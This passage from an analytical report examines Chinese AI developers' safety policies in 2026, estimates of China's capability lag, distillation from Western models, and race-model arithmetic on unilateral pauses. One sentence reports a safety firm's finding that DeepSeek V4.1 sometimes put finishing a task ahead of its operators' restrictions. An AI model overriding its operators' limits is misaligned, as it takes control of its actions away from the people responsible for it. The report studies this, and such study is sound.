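The state may also have been growing concerned by then, since Xi Jinping had asked for controllability as well as openness in July. Imitation is a reasonable guess at why Zhipu restricted its models, but the present evidence does not establish it.

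### DeepSeek and the two rulebooks

DeepSeek's case provides the most evidence because the company wrote its rules down. Its list of risks matches the four in the European Commission's Code of Practice, except that the Code also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

The resemblance goes further than the list:

- The AI Act defines systemic risk by the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. IT之家 reports that DeepSeek's policy concerns the "high-impact dual-use capabilities" (高影响力双重用途能力) of its own.
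- The Code treats a model's capabilities, its propensities and the tools available to it as sources of risk. DeepSeek also considers what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what resources it can use.
- The Code asks developers to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. DeepSeek requires one before it publishes L3 weights.
- The Code provides for outside evaluators and, where necessary, a public summary of the developer's framework. DeepSeek published a summary a week after an outside evaluation appeared.

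China's own early framework divides the subject differently. It dates from September 2024, according to AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework* describes the Chinese framework as starting with flaws in the technology, such as bias and poor interpretability, and then covering data, computing infrastructure, supply chains and the uses of AI. A company working only from the Chinese framework would probably not have arrived at DeepSeek's four risks.

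DeepSeek's committee, on the other hand, seems to be modelled on Chinese rules. China's trial rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require an organisation doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up a committee of at least seven people, including one chairperson and some vice-chairpersons. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and uses the official term for science and technology ethics, 科技伦理.

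The match is only partial, because the 2023 rules require some members from outside the organisation, while DeepSeek reportedly invites outsiders only when necessary. The subjects also differ. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments proposed more detailed ethics rules for AI, which focus on matters such as algorithmic bias, robustness and record-keeping, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. They would also require a second expert review of some activities, including systems that guide public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions. A company could follow these rules without testing whether its model helps someone make a pathogen.

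DeepSeek most likely wrote one policy with both European and Chinese regulators in mind, taking the risks from EU law and the committee from Chinese ethics rules. EU law also explains the decision to publish, while Chinese ethics rules do not. DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks by September 2025 but kept the results to itself, according to Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The main change in December 2026 was therefore public disclosure.

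There are good reasons for doubt, since anyone can use European vocabulary. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the research organisation METR, is a public-domain template policy based mainly on the Code. DeepSeek could have borrowed from that, or from an American laboratory, without worrying about a European fine.

DeepSeek could also have found much of this in China. Concordia AI, which it hired in 2026, had co-written a Chinese framework with red lines in July 2025. It is also not known whether the European Commission sent DeepSeek one of its requests for information. The European explanation also fits MiniMax poorly, because MiniMax depends more on foreign customers than most of its rivals do, yet Ding and Anderson name no comparable step by the company.

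Misuse explains DeepSeek's policy less well than it first seems. If hackers' use of its models had prompted the policy, DeepSeek should have moved early, but it published the policy after Tencent and Moonshot had changed their products. The policy also covers manipulation and loss of control, which the reported attacks did not involve. Incidents probably had more influence by alarming Beijing, whose draft then affected every developer.

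The American order of 19 October does not explain the policy well either. The Department of Homeland Security acted under a law on the security of government purchasing, and a promise about biological risks would do little to reassure an official who objects to Chinese software.

DeepSeek may also have felt freer to publish because Chinese officials had made the subject respectable. In November the Global Times, which had attacked the American slowdown two months before, favorably covered the safety company Fangcun AI. The newspaper's *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reported that Fangcun had found large safety improvements in DeepSeek V4.1, but also cases in which the model prioritized finishing a task over its operators' restrictions. Fangcun sells safety services and so has an interest in more testing. Even so, when a party newspaper prints such criticism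 of a national champion, it becomes less risky for that company to discuss its own flaws.

The outside assessment for DeepSeek was also more independent than most paid work. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings and that the fee did not depend on them. But if "0813" is a date, the assessment appeared more than three months after the model was ready, too late to prevent its release, though it could inform the next one.

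### Release limits and training limits

None of these measures is known to slow the training of a more capable model. Most of them limit what the public can get:

- Alibaba kept its weights, but customers can still use the model through its services.
- Zhipu delayed the weights of one model by up to two weeks.
- DeepSeek may hold back weights or stop a release, but its tiers apply to models it has already built.
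- The Ministry of Commerce would restrict exports and deployment abroad, which leaves a developer free to train the same model for use in China.

Tencent and Moonshot limited one narrow capability. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's founder, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyber attacks from the training data was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but could not eliminate all the risk. This method sacrifices little because the developer can keep improving the model at everything else.

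DeepSeek was expanding its training capacity in the meantime rather than slowing down. It described a platform for training AI agents in a paper with about 130 authors, including its founder, Liang Wenfeng. One production unit can run about 3 million test environments a day, or 380,000 at once, according to Al Bayan's *«ديب سيك» تختبر طريقة أكثر كفاءة وأماناً* (2026). DeepSeek presented the platform as a way to train more efficiently and reduce bad behaviour, so the work is partly safety research.

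The planning commission came closest to regulating training when one of its officials said that China intends to build security measures into the development process. That could mean anything from filling in a form to a compulsory pause before a large training run.

Closing the weights might indirectly slow some developers. Outsiders had made more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series, according to Global Times. If the best version stays closed, smaller companies that build on Qwen, many of them presumably Chinese, will have to start from a weaker model. Alibaba loses some free help from outside developers but keeps its lead over them.

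The second premise of the objection to one-sided restraint is that Chinese developers give up nothing comparable. If campaigners ask a Western laboratory to test a model before publishing its weights, they are asking for something similar to what several Chinese developers now do. The premise still holds if they ask it to pause training, because no Chinese developer is known to have done so.

### What a slower Western frontier would do to DeepSeek's tiers

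DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have built. In each risk area, a new model is L1 if it is less capable than the strongest open-weight model, L2 if it is at least as capable as that model but below the frontier, and L3 if it is at or above the frontier.

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a cyber test and the best closed American model scores 80. DeepSeek's new model scores 65, so it is L2. If American laboratories had slowed down and their best model had reached only 60, the same DeepSeek model would be L3, and the company could not publish the weights without documenting a sufficient safety margin.

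A slower Western frontier would therefore make DeepSeek's policy stricter for the same model. This follows from the definitions, but it is an inference about what DeepSeek would do. The company could rewrite its policy as soon as it became inconvenient, and would be most tempted to when publishing the weights would make it the world leader.

The effect may occur even if Western laboratories do not train more slowly. DeepSeek can compare its model only with models it can test. If an American company keeps its best model secret, the strongest one available for comparison may be older, and DeepSeek's model will reach L3 sooner.

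The tiers can also become looser. If another developer publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model, which scores 65, falls below the strongest open-weight model and drops to L1. It then no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though it is no less dangerous. The least careful developer can therefore lower the standard for everyone who uses such a rule, though DeepSeek could argue that criminals already have a better model.

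On the objection to one-sided restraint, the policy offers some reassurance about open weights but almost none about who leads in AI. In the example, DeepSeek might withhold the weights of its 65-point model and still sell access to it while training the next one. DeepSeek assesses its website and API separately, with filters in place.

### When a campaign deserves credit

Western employees petitioned for restraint in July, Amodei asked laboratories to slow down in September, and by early December four leading Chinese developers had restricted their models or their release plans. The order of these events doesn't show that the petition and Amodei's request caused the Chinese restrictions, though a campaigner could present it that way.

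By the same reasoning, Amodei would deserve credit for Chen Yixin's article, which appeared one day after his essay and which the minister had almost certainly written before the essay came out. The US order against DeepSeek, the planning commission's announcement and anything else that happened in October or November would also count as causes of the restrictions. The reasoning also does not explain why Zhipu acted in August.

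The restrictions were also much closer in content to what the Chinese government was asking for. Developers limited releases and hacking functions, while the petition and the essay were about the pace of AI development.

Western campaigns may still have had a slow, indirect influence. Western companies wrote safety frameworks partly under public pressure, European officials and experts drew on that work, and DeepSeek's policy resembles the European version. If so, campaigners deserve some credit for creating rules that others could copy, though this would not show that the next open letter to DeepSeek will work.

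To earn direct credit, a campaign would need evidence of this kind:

1. Campaigners made a specific demand of a named company, on a known date, before the company changed anything.
2. The company had not already planned the change. Internal documents or staff who were present would be the best evidence.
3. The change matches details of the demand that no regulator had asked for.
4. Similar companies that the campaigners left alone did not make the same change.

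Imagine that a campaign group asks five Chinese developers to publish biological risk tests and does not approach five similar ones. A year later, three of the first five have published tests, and so have two of the others. If the two sets of companies were otherwise alike, about two of the first five would have published anyway, so the campaign may have changed only one company's decision. With so few companies, even that difference could be due to chance.

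A single well-documented case could be more convincing. Suppose the group asks MiniMax to let a particular outside laboratory test its next model, several European customers repeat the request, and MiniMax agrees and cites those customers when it explains the decision to investors. If no regulator had asked for the test and Tencent had done nothing similar, there would be good reason to credit the campaign.

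## Estimating the Chinese lag and its dependence on Western models

The restrictions of late 2026 limit what Chinese developers release, but the companies can still train stronger models. How much of a Western delay they could offset depends on how far behind they are and whether they would keep improving without new Western models to learn from. Estimates from 2026 of the gap range from about six weeks to ten months, and much of that variation comes from the choice of test.

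### How to measure a lag

One way to measure a Chinese model's lag is to count the time between its release and that of the first frontier model to score at least as high on the same test. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) did this in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines several tests into a score out of 100. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

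That figure is backward-looking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 at the time, and we can't work out from the 3.4 months when Zhipu will reach that score. The forward lag is a forecast and can be much longer. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, another blogger, scaling01 (2026), estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind when Moonshot announced it in July. On the same index, Moonshot's trend suggested that it would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December, eight and a half months after Anthropic launched that model. Campaigners who want a laboratory to hold back a new capability need the forward lag to estimate when a Chinese developer will offer the same capability.

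One test can mislead, so researchers often combine many with item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. In the version that CAISI uses, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's closest American match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

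### What distorts the result

In July 2026 Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The blogger scaling01 points out that K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The blogger put K3 about six weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and four to five months behind on the broader index from Epoch AI, a research institute.

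Developers also choose which results to publish. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. It scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst.

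A model can do well on a public test because its developer trained it on the questions or on close imitations of them. Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models*, tested for this by comparing open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. They suspect the gap is larger still on real work, since big closed laboratories have more business customers and pay less attention to benchmark scores.

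Other errors could instead make the estimate of 8 to 10 months somewhat too high. People who keep their test questions secret often test Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them slightly badly. Ihle and colleagues also note that OpenAI had access to part of the FrontierMath material, which may have raised the closed models' scores.

Unreleased models distort the estimated lag because the calculation uses release dates. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected organisations did. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American laboratories test theirs for longer before release, which could hide about another month of lag. When a laboratory withholds its best model entirely, the public frontier is lower and the developers behind it appear closer than they are.

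The same gap in scores can also represent different lags in time, depending on how fast scores are rising. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Only weeks later, CAISI estimated the lag at eight months. A lead of 2.7% could be a few weeks' progress or most of a year's.

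### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI reported in May that the best open models had been four months behind the closed frontier, on average, since January. The difference was 8 points on its index. Epoch says the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gain would normally take seven months. But the best score in Epoch's table rose much faster than usual between early November 2025 and late April 2026, from about 150 to about 159. If open models improve only at the long-run rate, they will need more than four months to gain 8 points.

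The best-documented estimate of the lag in cyber attacks comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a longer test, the models had to attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

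AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It warned against applying the result to other skills. Open models had not yet matched the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with UK AISI on that model's cyber skills and puts its general ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the later Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

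The newest cyber estimate is from 16 October, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the estimate doesn't establish that the gap had widened since July.

| Source | Date (2026) | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open models, general ability | 4 months on average |
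| Ihle and colleagues | Not dated to the month | Best open models on 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general, 4 on cyber |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | July | Kimi K3, general ability | 1.5 months on one index, 4–5 on another |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 months |

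Four to eight months is a fair working range for the Chinese lag in general ability. I trust the upper half of that range more, because tests that developers cannot prepare for tend to show longer lags.

### Open models and Chinese models

Epoch AI's figure of four months compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country, so it groups OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with Chinese open models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with American closed ones. In spring 2026 this made little difference to the estimated Chinese lag, because the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch's table, Kimi K2.6, was open. When Ihle and colleagues repeated their analysis with only Chinese open models, their results for the period after July 2024 barely changed.

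A direct comparison of the two countries gives a longer lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been 7 months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. No Chinese model had led Epoch's index in that time. The data end in December 2025, so the average is weak evidence about Kimi K3.

The lag of open models and the lag of Chinese models could diverge now that Alibaba has withheld its flagship's weights. If the best Chinese models stay closed, open models may fall further behind while China as a whole does not. The open-model lag is more relevant to fears that criminals will download a dangerous model, while the Chinese lag is more relevant to fears about the Chinese state.

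### What Chinese developers take from Western work

Chinese developers build on methods that Western companies published. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits Google and OpenAI with the modern transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training, and the first reasoning models. Programmers in China and the United States also use the same free tools, such as PyTorch, a software library that began at Meta. If Western companies slowed frontier development, Chinese developers would still have these methods and tools and would lose only new Western results.

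Knowing that something can be done also helps a laboratory, because it can put its money into one approach instead of trying ten. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Similarly, in biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although DeepMind had published only limited information.

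Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, as Tencent's chief AI scientist presumably did when he left OpenAI. But the United States attracts more talent than it loses. According to Epoch, most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

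### How much distillation transfers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. NDTV Profit reports that, according to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI and American officials have made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot. Several leading Chinese laboratories have denied relying on distillation, but it is unclear whether any of the three companies Anthropic accused has responded to its figures.

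Moonshot did respond when the director of the White House science office later accused it, without public proof, of distilling Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5. According to ignacyr, in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that the two models were released only 37 days apart, too little time to train a leading model. This is a good reply to the claim that K3 came entirely from Fable 5, but a weaker one to the charge that Moonshot used Fable 5 for finishing touches, which take far less time, or that it had learned from earlier Claude models.

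DeepSeek has shown how well distillation can work. It trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on the outputs of its own R1, and Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the original | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
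| Distilled, middle | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest copy kept most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of R1's score on AIME. A developer that tested its copy only on MATH would think it had captured nearly all of R1's ability. The Qwen models had some ability before training on R1's answers, so distillation does not account for all of these scores.

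Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. That would be plenty to improve the later stages of training, but Epoch still doubts that distillation can make up for a tenth of a rival's computing power. It guesses, with little confidence, that distillation narrows that gap several-fold. Distilled models tend to do worse outside the subjects they were trained on, and a developer still has to run its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

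*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, similarly argues that distillation explains how a strong Chinese model gets close to the frontier cheaply late in development, but not how the developer built a strong model to begin with.

Other evidence of copying is harder to interpret. scaling01 noticed that since roughly August to October 2025, Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain this, but so could the fact that catching up is easier than leading, or that developers can train for the skills the index covers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results on cyber attacks. If Claude refuses to demonstrate attacks, a model trained on its outputs would learn little about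 them. But GLM-5.2 lagged less on cyber than it did overall, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

### Chinese strengths and the shortage of chips

Chinese developers have invented methods that others now use. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. Its group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning by scoring several answers to the same question against each other, which removes the need to train a second model as a judge. *America First*, a 2026 essay by mtslive that takes Chinese dependence on Western models seriously, accepts that several Chinese techniques have become central to American models.

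China also has many researchers and several strong companies. It produced 41% of the top AI papers in Stanford's count, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In November 2025 CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier, so the country's progress no longer depends on DeepSeek alone.

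Money has become less of a problem for Chinese developers. Zhipu was worth US$7 billion when it listed in January 2026 and about US$65 billion by mid-July, CAISI reports, although its 2025 revenue was only US$105 million. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also found investors. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so a shortage of power is unlikely to hold back its data centres.

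Chips are the main constraint. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies, and China's own chip production is behind. Companies can partly get around this by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Someone who had spoken to most of the leading Chinese laboratories described them, in an assessment published by PodRocket, as "heavily resource limited", with no immediate way to train on the American scale.

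Chinese developers achieve a lot with limited computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Some of that efficiency must come from Moonshot's own skill, and some probably comes from following approaches that others had already found.

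Epoch thinks the gap in ability is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because China cannot quickly make enough chips. The gap could widen if American companies use their larger supply of chips to run AI systems that speed up their research. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said the gap may already be "widening". The forecast is much less certain after those two or three years, since Chinese chipmakers may catch up.

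### Would a slower frontier slow the followers?

The director of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, argues that even a unilateral American pause would slow AI development worldwide, because foreign competitors would have no new American research to imitate and would need longer to make the discoveries themselves. mtslive makes a related argument in an essay, while acknowledging that it is speculative. If Chinese progress depends on copying public American models, Washington might slow everyone by slowing its own companies, without a treaty.

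Critics of a one-sided pause can accept that Chinese developers might well slow down, but still argue that American developers would slow down more, so the gap would shrink. An American pause also would not stop chip factories in China, and a Chinese developer near the frontier may have the staff and methods to continue without Western models.

Suppose two Chinese developers are each six months behind when American laboratories stop for a year. The first can only copy the Americans, so it catches up after six months and then stops. The second does its own research and keeps going at the same speed, so it is six months ahead when the Americans start again. For the first six months, we could not tell the two apart. A shrinking gap early in a pause would therefore not prove the critics right.

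Chinese developers are somewhere between copiers and independent researchers. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. This suggests that they are more than copiers, because a company that could simply follow instructions would not need to experiment so much. However, Chinese models have never led Epoch's general index. We would expect this from copiers, but also from capable researchers who cannot get enough chips.

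The effect on Chinese developers also depends on whether American companies delay releases or pause training. If Anthropic keeps training but releases its models later, Chinese developers wait longer for new models to copy, and Anthropic keeps its internal lead. If it stops training but keeps selling its current models, Chinese developers can continue learning from those until they catch up. The argument that followers slow down with the leader is therefore stronger for delayed releases than for paused training, although delaying releases does not slow development inside the laboratory.

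### What would settle the argument

mtslive proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model comes from the public abilities of American ones. A developer could do this by training the same model twice with the same computing power, once with Western outputs in the training data and once without, and then comparing the results on private tests. This would capture distillation but not borrowed ideas. No Chinese company has an obvious reason to run the experiment and publish it, so outsiders would have to approximate it with open models.

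They could also track offensive cyber capability, which American companies do not sell to the public. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, and Kimi K3 later scored 32%. If a Chinese developer reached 57% without access to a model that would demonstrate such attacks, distillation could not explain the score. Moonshot and Tencent have since cut offensive cyber functions from their models, however, so a low score on a released version might only reflect the cuts. Testers would need the version from before the cuts.

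The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 may provide a third test. With a lag of four to eight months, any effect on Chinese models is unlikely to be visible before spring 2027. If a Chinese model matches the best public American one on private tests and Chinese progress then continues at the same speed, Chinese developers can advance without Western models to copy. If progress slows, testers will still have to find out whether the cause was a lack of models to copy or a lack of chips. They could perhaps do this by checking whether Chinese companies with more computing power slowed down less.

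## Calculating whether a concession raises or lowers total risk

A concession may make a Western laboratory's next model safer while making a Chinese developer more likely to take the lead. Total risk falls if the first effect reduces risk by more than the second adds. Nobody can measure either effect well, but a simple calculation shows how large each would have to be for the critic or the campaigner to be right.

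### The race model

The objection's best formal support is a short technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on precautions. With two teams, the rules are:

- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
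- Safety costs speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. The leader starts with a capability lead of D.
- A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values the other team's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team knows how capable the other is. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − D. Winning that way gives the follower an expected payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

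s − D > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > D/e. The most safety the leader can sustain is s = D/e, or full safety if D is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead (D) of 0.3, the leader can sustain a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. If a concession meant to make the leader safer reduces its lead by a third, D falls to 0.2, the sustainable safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. The concession raises the risk only when the lead is small compared with the enmity. A leader with D = 0.7 could fall to 0.5 and still sustain full safety.

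Campaigners might also force the leader to be safer than the race allows. The paper doesn't discuss this case, but its rules imply that a moderate push can raise the risk of disaster while a stronger one lowers it. Take the same lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, and suppose that campaigners push the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.8. The follower wins by choosing a safety level just under 0.5, so the risk rises from 40% to 50%. If campaigners push the leader's level to 1, the follower can win at just under 0.7, and the risk falls to 30%. Because the follower wins in both cases, a critic who cares about who wins could reasonably object to both.

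### Later models and different results

In the race model, one team wins the only prize, and every precaution that makes a team's AI safer also slows the team down. Lawfare argues that AI has no finish line and that a leader's progress often helps its competitors catch up. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. If a Chinese developer leads for three months and then falls behind again, the race model overstates the West's loss.

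The two countries may also have different goals. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services rather than build artificial general intelligence (AGI). But companies can be more ambitious than officials. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) mention in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence.

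Some precautions help a company compete. A business that lets an AI agent read its email will prefer one that ignores instructions hidden in the messages. Few customers pay extra for a model that refuses to help with pathogens, so the assumption that precautions put a company at a disadvantage fits safeguards against biological misuse better.

Later models disagree most about how countries weigh disaster against defeat. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) supports the objection to one-sided restraint. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses security. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that a disaster would hurt both sides, so fear of it cancels out when each side decides whether to move first.

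That cancelling requires that each side's choice make little difference to the chance of disaster. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and still wins has none. A catastrophe can also do more harm than winning does good in this model, but not in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries behave alike. With the paper's low setting for uncertainty, its formulas give these results:

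- If catastrophe is less than about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.4 and 3.6 times, the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing.
- Above about 3.6 times, both pause.

The middle result matters most for the objection, because in that case the leader pauses alone out of self-interest. The leader already has a good chance of winning, so it gains little from taking a large risk. If the two countries are level, neither pauses alone until catastrophe is about nine times as bad as victory is good. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But under its formulas, a pause is not always the better choice.

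*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed over time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger is low and slow down if it is high, when racing is no longer a stable outcome. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When they slow down, the firm in front stops at a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, even while the firm behind is still racing to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

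The two papers also disagree about openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead in secret before its rival responds. Teams in the first model choose only once, while firms in the second can watch their rivals and react. The second model is closer to how laboratories behave, so a demand to disclose internal capabilities is probably less risky than Armstrong and colleagues' older paper implies.

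### How much of its lead a pause costs

A lag calculation needs three numbers. Let g be the follower's lag in months and d the length of a full pause by the leader. Let f be the follower's dependence, the share of its progress that stops when the frontier stops. The follower gains (1 − f)d months during the pause, so the remaining lag is

g − (1 − f)d

If the leader is four months ahead (g = 4) and pauses for three months, an independent follower (f = 0) ends up one month behind. A follower that depends on the leader for half of its progress (f = 0.5) ends up 2.5 months behind. The follower catches up after a pause of g/(1 − f) months, which is four months in the first case and eight in the second, and overtakes the leader if the pause lasts longer.

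Estimates from 2026 put g at roughly four to eight months for general ability, but nobody has measured f, and critics sometimes assume whichever value suits their argument. mtslive points out that some people say both that China will overtake a paused America and that China has advanced by copying American models. The first claim needs a low f, while the second implies a high one.

In one respect, the formula also understates how much of its lead a laboratory loses by pausing. It assumes that the follower stops gaining from copying at once, although the follower can go on copying the paused laboratory's existing models. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes instead in *Agreements Have a Clock* that copying fades as the gap closes. If half of the follower's initial progress comes from copying, it draws level after about 5.5 months under Gan's formula, rather than eight.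 After a three-month pause, it would be 1.5 months behind, rather than 2.5.

In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. He took both figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they imply that the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. He says the 81% is a result of the model, not a measurement. If Chinese developers depend on the leader less than that, they would catch up in less than 12 months.

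Leakage follows from the same numbers. Campaigners want the pause to keep a new capability out of the world for d months. If the follower gets there first, the delay lasts only g/(1 − f) months, so

leakage = 1 − g / ((1 − f)d)

and leakage is zero if the pause ends before the follower draws level. The table assumes a lag of four months and uses the simpler formula.

| Length of pause | Independent follower (f = 0) | Half-dependent follower (f = 0.5) |
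|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month behind, no leakage | 2.5 months behind, no leakage |
| 6 months | Level after 4 months, leakage one third | 1 month behind, no leakage |
| 12 months | Level after 4 months, leakage two thirds | Level after 8 months, leakage one third |

Even with no leakage, a three-month pause that delays the capability by the full three months also uses up between 1.5 and three months of a four-month lead. A critic who worries about the lead and a campaigner who cares about the delay can therefore both be right about that pause.

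A demand aimed at a single company can fail even if no Chinese developer follows. If campaigners stop only Anthropic, OpenAI may release the same capability within weeks. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that when one of three competing laboratories slows down, the others slow only part of the way, so risk falls much less than under a rule for all three.

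### A risk calculation with invented numbers

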